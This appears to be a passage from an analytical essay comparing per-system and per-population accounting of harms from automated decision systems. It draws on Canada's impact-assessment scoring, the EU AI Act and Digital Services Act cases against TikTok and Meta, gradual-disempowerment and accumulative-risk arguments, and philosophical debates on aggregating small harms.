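In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), a reply to Douek, the legal scholar Kate Klonick objected that calling some things "systemic" and others not doesn't amount to systems thinking, which has to explain how the parts affect each other. The point has some force for appeals, which are one of the parts. If 1,000 users win appeals over the same kind of post, the company has good evidence of a faulty rule, provided that somebody counts the appeals. Appeals alone cannot correct a moderation system, but they can help.

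Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, worries that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, seems to rest on a hope that enough procedures could make the governance of human behaviour "systematized, calculable, and predictable". Error rates hide how serious each error is, since wrongly removing a holiday photo and wrongly removing the only video of a police beating each count as one error.

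### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has made per-system accounting routine for its federal departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an impact assessment before it puts an automated decision system into use. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that this includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision.

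The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 version). Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52. The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the kind of decision. Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's level: Level I is up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above 75%.

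The level determines how much human authority the system needs. In the Directive's 2023 text, software at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, while at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. A Level III system needs approval from the deputy head, who runs the department, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The 2023 text required no approval for Levels I and II, but the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve these too. The draft would also have departments record complaints and staff overrides of the software, and use these records to find and correct faults, which partly answers Klonick's point. The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI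 in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials among the changes.

Among existing systems, this comes closest to giving humans authority over a whole policy, since a named person or body can refuse to let the software operate. But the scoring makes that protection easy to lose. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it at Level III. If the department has taken enough precautions to earn the deduction, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. The precautions may well justify the lower level, but they also give the department a reason to look for extra mitigation points.

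The questions barely measure how many people a system affects. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about what proportion of a programme's clients the system will cover, in bands from "0 to 25%" to "100%". A department can choose "100%" whether its programme has 400 clients or 4 million. It must rate how severely a decision could affect the rights, health or economic interests of individuals, and how severely being "wrongfully included or overlooked" could affect them, but it doesn't have to estimate how many people this is likely to happen to. The guidance on the tool does mention numbers, as a reason to review an assessment more often. More frequent review is sensible, but it happens after the impact level has been set, so two systems with identical answers get the same level even if one of them makes a thousand times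 as many errors.

A Canadian assessment illustrates the gap. New information about a past job can require officers to recalculate someone's Employment Insurance, and about 300,000 such recalculations arise every year. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on an earlier version of the tool, describes a model to reduce the backlog. The model sorts older claims by whether the benefit would probably go up, go down or stay the same, so that the department can close those in the last category. The department answered that the system would have "little to no impact" on claimants' economic interests, which added one point to its score. Connecting to other IT systems added four. The system scored 30 points in total, which placed it at Level I and meant that it required no approval or outside review.

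The department reports that the model is 90% accurate at picking out the claims whose benefit should stay the same. The most serious mistake it describes is marking a claim as unchanged when the claimant was due more money. The 90% figure could mean that 90% of the claims the model marks as unchanged really are, in which case every 100,000 closed claims include 10,000 that should have changed, some of them underpayments. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that are really unchanged, in which case it doesn't show how many underpaid people the model misses. Random spot checks by staff may catch some of the mistakes, and an officer will recalculate if a claimant asks, but somebody who doesn't know that she is owed money has little reason to ask. Level I may still be right for this system, but the assessment doesn't contain the number needed to show that.

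### The EU and American federal rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a list instead of a score to identify high-risk systems. A system is treated as high-risk if its intended use appears in an annex covering eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement, and access to essential services. Software that decides whether to grant or withdraw public benefits is on the list, so the benefit screen would be high-risk. Its developer would have to test it, manage its risks throughout its life, state how accurate it is, and design it so that people can oversee it. A public agency would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate, so the developer and the agency would still choose between 70 and 80.

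Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming documents into categories. Software that profiles individuals can never use the exemption. The developer assesses whether its own system is exempt and must document that assessment. But a narrow task can still do much harm when repeated many times. If a document sorter for the 2 million renewals misfiles one form in 200, and each misfiled form leads to a missed deadline, 10,000 people lose their benefits even though no software judged whether they qualified. A regulator could reply that the sorter materially influenced the outcomes and never deserved the exemption, but that may become clear only after people have lost their benefits.

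Under Article 7(2), when the European Commission is deciding whether to add a use to the list, it must consider how widely the system is used and the harm's "ability to affect multiple persons", as well as how severe the harm is and whether it can be reversed. However, the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and the number of people affected doesn't by itself make an unlisted system high-risk.

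None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which became law separately from the changes to Article 22, delayed them when it entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

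American federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, known as M-25-21. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, and it presumes that certain uses qualify, including decisions about federal benefits. The agency must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who oversee it and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using a high-impact system that falls short, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. This requirement is stronger than anything in Colorado's new act, which dropped impact assessments. But the memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover the grocery service or the social media company.

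### Accurate systems with large effects

These rules all impose duties on whole systems, but they mostly decide which systems to cover by the importance of a single decision. The grocery surcharge therefore falls outside them, much as it falls outside Article 22. The AI Act covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but leaves out most other pricing. It lists systems intended to influence how people vote, but a company that ranks its feed to keep people scrolling doesn't have that intention, even if the feed changes 20,000 votes. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommendation software of the largest social media platforms to the list, but the final Act omitted it.

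A longer list would only partly help, because the audits check for malfunctions, and the grocery surcharge is not one. The more accurately the service's software predicts how customers will respond to a higher price, the more money the service can collect. An audit could likewise find nothing wrong with a feed that predicts exactly what people will click on.

Defenders of per-system accounting can accept part of this criticism. A regulator could add questions to a form such as Canada's about how many people the system will affect in a year and how much money it will move. The grocery service could answer both from its own records. The defenders would resist going further, because they regard a system as the largest unit that one party can be responsible for. The operator can test its software before launch, examine its own logs, change the cut-off and compensate people. It has no such control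 over food prices across a country, which also depend on harvests, wages and competitors' prices. If a law made the operator responsible for those prices, officials would have trouble telling it what to do differently.

This is a good argument about whom to hold responsible, though it is harder to apply when a vendor builds the software and 156 employers use it, as with the hiring models from pymetrics. The AI Act has to divide the duties between developer and user for this reason. An operator could also split one system into several to make each look small. The argument is weaker when applied to what to measure. A city measures the air its residents breathe as well as the smoke from each chimney, and the air measurement is useful even though no single factory is responsible for the total.

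## The view that effects on the whole population should count

Under per-population accounting, an investigator starts with a shared condition, such as food prices or the fairness of an election, and works out how much of a change in it comes from automated decisions. A city might trace its dirty air back to factories in the same way.

### Smuha's three kinds of harm

The strongest case for this approach comes from *Beyond the individual* (Smuha 2021), an article on European law that distinguishes three kinds of harm. Individual harm is a wrongful setback to one person's interests. Collective harm is the sum of such setbacks to the members of a group, who may be strangers to each other. Societal harm is a wrongful setback to an interest held by society as a whole, and it goes beyond the sum of individual interests. If a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against people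 of colour, each of them suffers individual harm, and together they suffer collective harm. The discrimination also causes societal harm, because everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

Size alone therefore doesn't make a harm societal. The grocery surcharge is a collective harm at most, since the 600 million dollars is the sum of 40 million losses of 15 dollars. It may not even be a collective harm, because Smuha counts only wrongful setbacks and a price rise is generally lawful. The 20,000 voters in the social media feed example have no private losses to add up, but everyone in the country, including people who have never opened the app, has an interest in a fair election. The benefit screen can cause all three kinds of harm. Besides the losses to 10,000 claimants, it can weaken the rule of law if officials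 no longer understand the decisions they must answer for, and this affects people who will never claim a benefit.

One way to distinguish a sum of individual harms from a societal harm is to imagine full compensation. If the grocery service refunds every customer, no harm remains, but if the social media company pays each of the 20,000 voters 1,000 dollars, the same candidate still holds office. Smuha's argument is therefore about public effects, and someone could accept all of it and still think that 40 million losses of 15 dollars are no worse than one such loss.

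### Why individual rights miss societal harm

Smuha gives three reasons why societies cannot leave such harm to individuals and their lawyers. The knowledge gap problem is that people often don't know a system has affected them, and could not prove it if they did. A voter would have to show what she would have seen under the old ranking and how she would then have voted. The threshold problem is that her own loss may fall below the point at which a challenge is worth its cost. The egocentrism problem is that she may have agreed to the practice in return for a benefit, such as a free service, but her consent does not protect the other people it affects.

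Better disclosure would narrow the knowledge gap, and cheaper lawsuits would ease the threshold problem. The egocentrism problem is harder to solve because it would remain even if every user were fully informed. Each of the 10 million voters might reasonably prefer the new feed, since it is more entertaining and her refusal would not change the election. Kahn's travellers to Ithaca were in the same position when each took the car.

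Smuha draws on environmental law, because pollution also does its damage slowly, through repetition, and often without a victim who can sue. She proposes that operators publish an impact assessment before they introduce a system that could affect society, and that the public be able to comment on it in important cases. A public agency would monitor effects on society, much as the European Environment Agency monitors the environment. If a public authority skipped these steps, any member of the public could go to court without having to prove a personal loss. Smuha thinks lawmakers should explore extending such rights to private services that have become part of public life, such as social media. She concedes that an oil spill is much easier to measure than damage to the rule of law.

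### Harms that are small or lawful

Unlike Smuha, who starts from society, Lu (2024), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, starts from small harms to individuals. Lu argues that AI often erodes people's privacy, autonomy, equality or safety in ways too slight to notice, so the harms add up while regulators miss them. The problem is worse because nobody has to answer for the harm and outsiders can't see how the system works. Lu compares laws in the United States, the EU and Japan and finds that they either overlook some types of harm or ignore cumulative effects. Lu proposes individual rights over AI systems, duties to disclose harm, and assessments that cover compounded harms. The individual rights are included because assessments of whole groups can overlook differences between people.

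Disclosure would help people whom a screen has wrongly marked ineligible. It would help the grocery customers less, because they can already see what they pay.

Sweden's National Board of Trade, a government agency, is more concerned with effects that break no law. Its *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) argues that EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and identifiable individual harm, so the cumulative effects of lawful ranking, recommendation and nudging mostly fall between legal categories. Some of these effects are commercial. If an online marketplace moves a foreign brand from the first page of results to the third, no shopper suffers a noticeable loss, but the brand may lose most of its sales. The agency compares this to a trade barrier.

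Heidi Lund, the adviser who presents the analysis for the National Board of Trade, wants regulators to use existing laws better, with more access to companies' data and stronger supervision. She does not ask for new legislation. The phrase "blind spot" in the report's subtitle seems a little too strong, because one of the existing laws already requires the largest platforms to consider the effects of lawful ranking.

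### The Digital Services Act

This law is the Digital Services Act, which Keller criticised for its faith in procedure. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million active users a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" in four groups:

1. the spread of illegal content;
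2. negative effects on fundamental rights, including free expression, privacy and consumer protection;
3. negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
4. negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental wellbeing.

The companies must do this at least once a year, and before they launch a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. They must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and whether their recommendation software contributes to it. Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the software. Once a year an independent auditor, whom the company pays, checks whether it has met its duties. If the auditor is not satisfied, the company has a month to say what it will change, or to justify not following the auditor's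 recommendations.

A sufficiently large social media company would therefore have to consider how its new ranking could affect an election, even if all the posts were lawful and no voter complained. Article 22 of the GDPR and Colorado's act do not require this.

However, the 45 million threshold is based on the number of users, not on harm. With 44 million users in the EU, the company can shift the margin in one country by 40,000 votes without having to assess anything, but with 46 million users who mostly share recipes, it has to meet all the duties. Someone who opens the app once a month counts as much as someone who scrolls for five hours a day. If every resident of a country of 5 million people got their news from one local platform, it would still have only a ninth of the users needed. The rules also don't cover the benefits agency, because it is not a platform, or the grocery service,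 if it sells only its own goods.

The line does have a practical advantage, because a regulator can count users before any harm occurs, whereas the harm is unknown until somebody assesses it. But companies dispute even the number of users. The fashion retailer Zalando, which sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, argued that only about 30 million people had seen the other sellers' offers. In September 2025 the EU's General Court counted all 83 million of Zalando's users, because the company could not show which of them had not seen those offers.

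Once a company is above the Act's threshold, the Act sets no level of harm at which an outsider must approve the company's ranking policy. The company assesses its own risks first, and the European Commission can intervene if it considers the assessment or the precautions inadequate.

### Enforcement against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has already used these powers to end one policy, without any user having to prove a loss. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave users points for activities such as watching and liking videos. The Commission objected that TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them and promised not to bring them back, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August 2024.

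Cases about the main apps have taken longer. In February 2026 the European Commission's preliminary findings criticised TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company reportedly hoped for sales of up to 186 billion dollars in 2025, which would put the limit at about 11 billion dollars.

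In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta's Facebook and Instagram. According to Eunews (2026), 52 members of the European Parliament urged it to act faster because the case had been open since May 2024. A spokesperson replied in September that a comparable American case had lasted three years, and that the Commission had not yet received an offer good enough to close its own.

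The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, concerns how the feed ranks videos. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends, and the Commission believes that an endless series of videos about sadness or body image can damage the user's mental health. It suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on the preferences users state. A senior official admitted that the EU was targeting a business model based on engagement, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). TikTok can still contest the findings.

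A moderator who checks one video at a time could approve every video in such a series. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains that TikTok acknowledges the problem and tries to break up series of similar videos. In its 2025 risk assessment, the company concluded that its precautions had reduced the risk from medium-high to medium. But it gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also included overuse and social comparison. As evidence, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. These repetitive videos do not break its rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also sets its own consequence threshold and did not state how much repetition it tolerates.

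The November findings partly answer the Swedish complaint, because they concern the cumulative effect of permitted videos. However, that effect builds up in each user, much like the effect of the repeated loan adverts that worry data protection regulators. The Commission opened a case about TikTok and election risks in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. But the findings against TikTok that Isola lists from 2026 concern wellbeing and the protection of minors. The Commission's first fine under the Act, 120 million euros for X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of adverts and obstacles to researchers, all of which are much easier to prove than an effect on an electorate.

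In September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would restrict addictive design in services that minors can use (National Law Review, *EU KIDS Act*). On 11 November it proposed a Digital Fairness Act for consumers in general. The Act's ban on manipulative interfaces would apply to every trader with an online interface, with no threshold of 45 million users, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Act would also prohibit some harmful personalised prices, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. This rule would not affect the grocery service, which charges everyone the same extra 30 cents. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuing to use a service would count as a consumer's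 decision, so the law could cover a design that keeps people scrolling even if they buy nothing.

The proposal would let users switch addictive features off. Some members of the European Parliament object that users should instead have to switch them on, as The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports. Neither version would do much about effects on an election, because each voter can change only her own feed, which is the egocentrism problem again. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

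### Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that incremental changes could eventually cost people control over society, even if no AI system suddenly seizes power. In their account, AI first replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government, one improvement at a time. People then have less influence through voting and buying. Institutions also have less reason to serve people, because they do so partly out of need. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, but that reason weakens if AI supplies both the revenue and the force.

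The losses can reinforce each other. Companies that gain economic power can shape culture and politics, and political changes can give them still more economic power. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe. Every step could look like an improvement to the people who took it, and an auditor who checked each decision or system might never find a mistake.

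One objection is that people would have capable AI too. A voter whose assistant can read every bill and warn her about the harmful ones may end up with more influence than she has now. One reply is that her assistant would face the same problem as the travellers to Ithaca. It could tell her that automation was weakening workers' influence, but a company that kept its human staff for that reason might still lose business to one that didn't. Governments sometimes solve such problems, for example by limiting pollution for all companies at once. The argument makes gradual disempowerment plausible but doesn't show that governments would fail to act in time.

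*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different route, called accumulative risk. Smaller disruptions such as manipulation, surveillance and economic upheaval build up and interact, weakening society's ability to recover, until a further shock that a healthier society would have survived leads to collapse. The paper contrasts this with decisive risk, an abrupt catastrophe caused by very advanced AI, which is the focus of most discussion. Accumulative risk also differs from gradual disempowerment, which could happen while everything seemed to work well, because things go visibly wrong before the collapse.

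The weak point is that societies also repair damage. Suppose disruptions add 2 points of damage a year, and society repairs a tenth of the accumulated damage each year. The total can't rise above 20, because at that level repairs also remove 2 points a year. If collapse requires 30 points, it never happens. But if the disruptions also halve the rate of repair, perhaps because people who distrust each other can't agree on remedies, the total rises towards 40, passing the 30 needed for collapse. The risk of collapse therefore depends on how much the disruptions damage society's ability to recover.

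Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that another model of AI risk needs a wider range of causal mechanisms. This argument is a good reason to investigate accumulative risk, but it is not evidence that such risk is likely. Both accounts support monitoring measures such as workers' share of national income and trust in the courts, but neither would give a regulator sufficient grounds to stop a particular company's policy.

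### Vagueness, lawful outcomes and responsibility

Critics object that societal harm is too vague a standard to limit anyone's power. The law firm Slaughter and May asks how platforms can comply with the Digital Services Act while pursuing the legitimate commercial aim of attracting users. If a company can't tell beforehand when an enjoyable feed becomes harmful, officials can decide afterwards, and the law limits the company much more than it limits the officials. EDRi (2026) replies that lawmakers designed the Act for exactly this kind of risk, but that doesn't make the standard clearer.

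Smuha's better reply is to break an abstract interest into parts that people can measure, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. Such an index can show that a country's courts have deteriorated, but investigators need other methods, such as experiments on feeds, to show that software is to blame. Vague rules can also help companies. Nobody had specified in advance what to measure, so TikTok could choose evidence that did not measure the problem. A published limit on how many similar videos a feed may show in a row would constrain both TikTok and the Commission.

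Letting officials object to lawful outcomes is also risky. The feed has no neutral ranking to compare with, since the old ranking influenced votes too. An official who calls the 40,000-vote shift harmful may seem to be saying the other candidate should have won, and she may owe her job to that candidate's party. PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* notes that the American government has criticised the EU's actions against large technology companies on censorship grounds, and that the dispute has led to tariff threats.

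A supporter of per-population accounting can answer that the problem is the company's power to shift a close election without anyone outside knowing, whichever candidate benefits. Lawmakers could require the company to disclose ranking changes before an election, or forbid them in the last six weeks, without taking a view on who should win. A freeze would keep any bias the old ranking had, but it would stop the company from adding more at the last moment. The Commission's suggestion about viewing time is similar because it concerns a signal, not a topic. The Commission's case against TikTok still depends on the judgement that repeated lawful videos about sadness or body image are harmful, so the objection still partly applies. TikTok could at least challenge a final decision in the EU's courts.

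It can also be impossible to name a responsible party. Smuha notes that several companies may supply parts of a system, many people within an organisation may influence how it works, and many organisations may use it. Suppose ten companies' feeds each shift the margin by 4,000 votes towards a candidate who would otherwise have lost by 30,000. The total shift is 40,000, so the candidate wins. But if any one feed were removed, the shift would still be 36,000, so each company can truthfully say that the candidate would have won without its feed.

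Courts could handle some of these cases as a group. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that collective lawsuits can provide proof and remedies when combined conduct does substantial harm but gives no individual a claim. A court might hold each of the ten companies responsible for a tenth of the effect, though only if the law already prohibited what they did. Smuha's monitoring agency could report the combined shift without having to identify a culprit, and lawmakers could then set the same rule for all ten companies. When a single company causes the whole shift, as in the original example, it is clear who has to change the policy, even though the votes have already been cast.

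## Whether small harms to many people add up morally

If ten companies' feeds together swing an election, but any nine of them would have produced the same result, each company may claim that it did nothing wrong. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) calls this kind of reasoning a mistake in "moral mathematics". In his simplest example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act itself harms nobody.

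The ten companies are a harder case, even if swinging an election counts as a harm. The candidate was 30,000 votes behind. If any three companies had left their feeds alone, the other seven would have shifted only 28,000 votes and she would have lost. But there are 120 ways to pick three companies out of ten, so no particular three are to blame. Parfit faced a similar problem and considered what each person knew or had reason to believe. On that approach, a company that shifts votes while expecting its rivals to do the same is hard to excuse.

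### Parfit's Harmless Torturers

In Parfit's best-known example, a thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference made by any single turn, but by the end he is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls these men the Harmless Torturers and thinks each acts as wrongly as he did under the old method.

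Parfit gives two possible explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people, and the total is as large as one victim's agony. Parfit believes this. If pain could not get imperceptibly worse, no single turn would make a victim worse off, yet after a thousand turns he is plainly in agony. But many people deny that anyone can be harmed without noticing it, so Parfit recommends the less controversial explanation that the torturers act wrongly because of what they do together.

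That explanation has critics too. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* defends a version of it but reports Eggleston's objection that the explanation makes mere participation in a group matter morally, although Parfit elsewhere refuses to credit people with a share of what their group achieves. In *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts Parfit's conclusion but disputes his arguments for it.

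Jeff McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, leaves the group out of his explanation. He imagines a thousand "Inflictors" who each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand people. No two Inflictors share a victim, so a million people each feel one slight pain. Each Inflictor causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer whose shocks are just as slight, but McMahan thinks her act is much less serious because nobody ends up in agony. On his account, it matters a great deal whether an act adds to a severe harm that some individual suffers, regardless of whether the rest of that harm comes from accomplices, strangers or insect bites.

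The grocery service looks like an Inflictor, since it takes 15 dollars a year from each of 40 million customers. But this depends on what other companies charge the same customers. If a hundred companies each add a similar surcharge, a household that uses all of them loses 1,500 dollars a year, and a poor household may fall behind on its rent. The grocery service then contributes to a serious harm, even if it never coordinated with the other 99 companies.

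Pollution has the same structure, and the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed it in *Harm to Others* (1984). Andrew Kernohan's *Rights against Polluters* (1995) summarises Feinberg's idea of an accumulative harm as one that many people's actions bring about although no single person's action is enough to cause it. For example, exhaust from a city full of cars hurts people even though no one car emits enough to hurt anybody. Kernohan's earlier article, *Accumulative Harms and the Interpretation of the Harm Principle* (1993), applies this idea to the liberal principle that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Officials who apply that principle to one driver at a time can never justify limiting exhaust fumes, but they can if they ask whether restricting all drivers would prevent harm.

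### A policy as a single act

The puzzle about many contributors does not arise when one operator makes all the decisions. Kernohan thinks the language of rights works well for pollution from a single source, and the grocery service is the single source of its surcharge. The service resembles Parfit's torturer under the old method, who turns one switch a thousand times. We can condemn him for the total effect of what he does, without a theory about sets of acts.

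The operator's responsibility is even clearer, because its managers act only once, when they adopt the policy. Without it, customers would have kept all 600 million dollars. A manager who defends the surcharge by saying that 30 cents is trivial is describing a single charge, but she adopted the policy that produced all of them.

Although the software arrived at the 30 cents, she chose its objective and left it to work out the price. What she could foresee affects how much blame she deserves, but the company caused the total either way. If she keeps the policy once the total appears in the company's accounts, she is making a new choice with full knowledge.

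It would also be a poor defence for her to say that the company has 40 regional pricing policies that each move only 15 million dollars, because the same company adopted all 40. McMahan discusses a similar worry from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who noted that people could organise themselves to bring about a bad result for which none of them is fully responsible. If the law punished only those who seriously hurt one victim, the old torturers could escape punishment by rewiring their buttons to spread each man's shocks over all the victims. An operator that answers only for large effects on single customers has a similar reason to spread its effects over many customers.

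The argument is weaker when the operators are truly separate, as with the 156 employers that used pymetrics. It also leaves open how bad it is to take 600 million dollars in amounts of 15 dollars each, even if the grocery service is fully responsible for doing so.

### Three views on adding losses

Alastair Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends full aggregation, the view that enough small harms can outweigh any single grave one. He argues through a chain of comparisons. A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but it is better for one person to sprain an ankle than for billions of people to have mild headaches. Likewise, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through graver injuries until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If each comparison holds, and if A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then one death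 is better than some vast number of headaches. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject either one of the comparisons or the assumption that links them.

Norcross thinks most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, but few people believe the government must impose one, even though higher limits bring only convenience. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) also argues from risk that it is better for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying than for all of them to have a headache for a day. Those risks amount to about five deaths, and one death is better than five, so one death is also better than five million headaches.

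The usual objection to adding up small harms is that it can justify letting one person suffer greatly to spare many people a minor loss. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines that electrical equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. To free him, his rescuers must turn off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, and each person may object only on his own account. Jones's objection to the pain is therefore compared with each viewer's objection to missing 15 minutes of football, not with all the viewers'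 objections combined.

Not everyone shares the intuition. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) wrote that he could imagine some Harvard philosophers stopping the broadcast, but that the example fails as an appeal to common moral convictions.

Parfit had a more systematic objection, which *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes. Suppose a community of just over a million people can give one person half a million extra minutes of life, about a year, or give one extra minute to each of the million others. If the community faces this choice once for each member and always picks the year because it seems obviously more important, everyone gains half a million minutes but forgoes a million. Each person ends up with about a year less of life than if the community had always picked the single minutes, even though each choice looked generous. The argument is weaker against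 Scanlon's example, since the viewers will not take turns under the equipment. It is much stronger for a large operator, whose policies repeatedly affect the same customers.

Scanlon allowed that a lesser harm might sometimes count against a greater one, and *On the Concept of a Morally Relevant Harm* cites works by several philosophers who discuss this remark. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Alex Voorhoeve (2014) develops the idea into a full principle, limited aggregation. He starts from two common judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Limited aggregation fits both judgements, and *On Limited Aggregation* sets out its steps. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they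 stand to gain and the worse off they already are. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the greatest sum of the claims that count.

The chief objection is that this filter can produce strange reversals. Suppose, for simplicity, that the strength of a claim is the money at stake, and that a claim counts only if it is at least half as large as the strongest claim against it. The choice is between saving 1,000 people from losing 10 dollars each and saving 300 others from losing 19 dollars each. All the claims count, so the first group wins by 10,000 dollars to 5,700. Now two people who would lose 35 dollars each join the first group, and one person who would lose 30 dollars joins the second. Although the people joining the first group have more at stake, the second group now wins by 5,730 dollars to 70, because the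 10-dollar claims are less than half of 30 and no longer count.

Joe Horton argues that every version of limited aggregation faces either this problem or a related one, in which two groups that would each win separately lose when combined. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart denies that the objection is fatal. It is still awkward for a regulator, because a company could change the verdict on a policy by finding one customer with a somewhat larger loss.

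### The grocery surcharge on each view

Under full aggregation, whether the surcharge is wrong depends on who receives the 600 million dollars that customers lose. If the money goes to owners who are richer than the customers, the customers probably need it more, and the surcharge does more harm than good. If the company spends it on a pay rise for badly paid drivers, the surcharge could do more good than harm. On Norcross's view the 15-dollar losses always count, but judging the surcharge also requires tracing where the money went.

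Scanlon's view has trouble when the same money goes to a small number of owners. Suppose the company has 100,000 owners, who each receive 6,000 dollars. If only the size of each person's loss mattered, one owner's objection to losing 6,000 dollars would outweigh the objections of all the customers who pay 15 dollars each, and a company could justify almost any small surcharge by having few owners. A defender of Scanlon can answer that other things matter too, such as whether the owner had any right to expect the money. Voorhoeve's principle also helps a little, because it is about wellbeing rather than dollars, and 6,000 dollars may hardly change a rich investor's life.

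The surcharge, however, does not put anyone in Jones's position. Even if no number of 15-dollar losses could outweigh one person's agony, it doesn't follow that the losses count for nothing, as a defender of per-decision accounting might conclude. The alternative to the surcharge is another small cost, such as a slightly higher price for a service under human control. Suppose the company hires a board to approve its pricing, and the board drops the surcharge. If the board costs 20 million dollars a year, each customer pays 50 cents to save 15 dollars, and all three views support it. All three would oppose a board that costs 800 million dollars a year, because each customer would pay 20 dollars to save 15.

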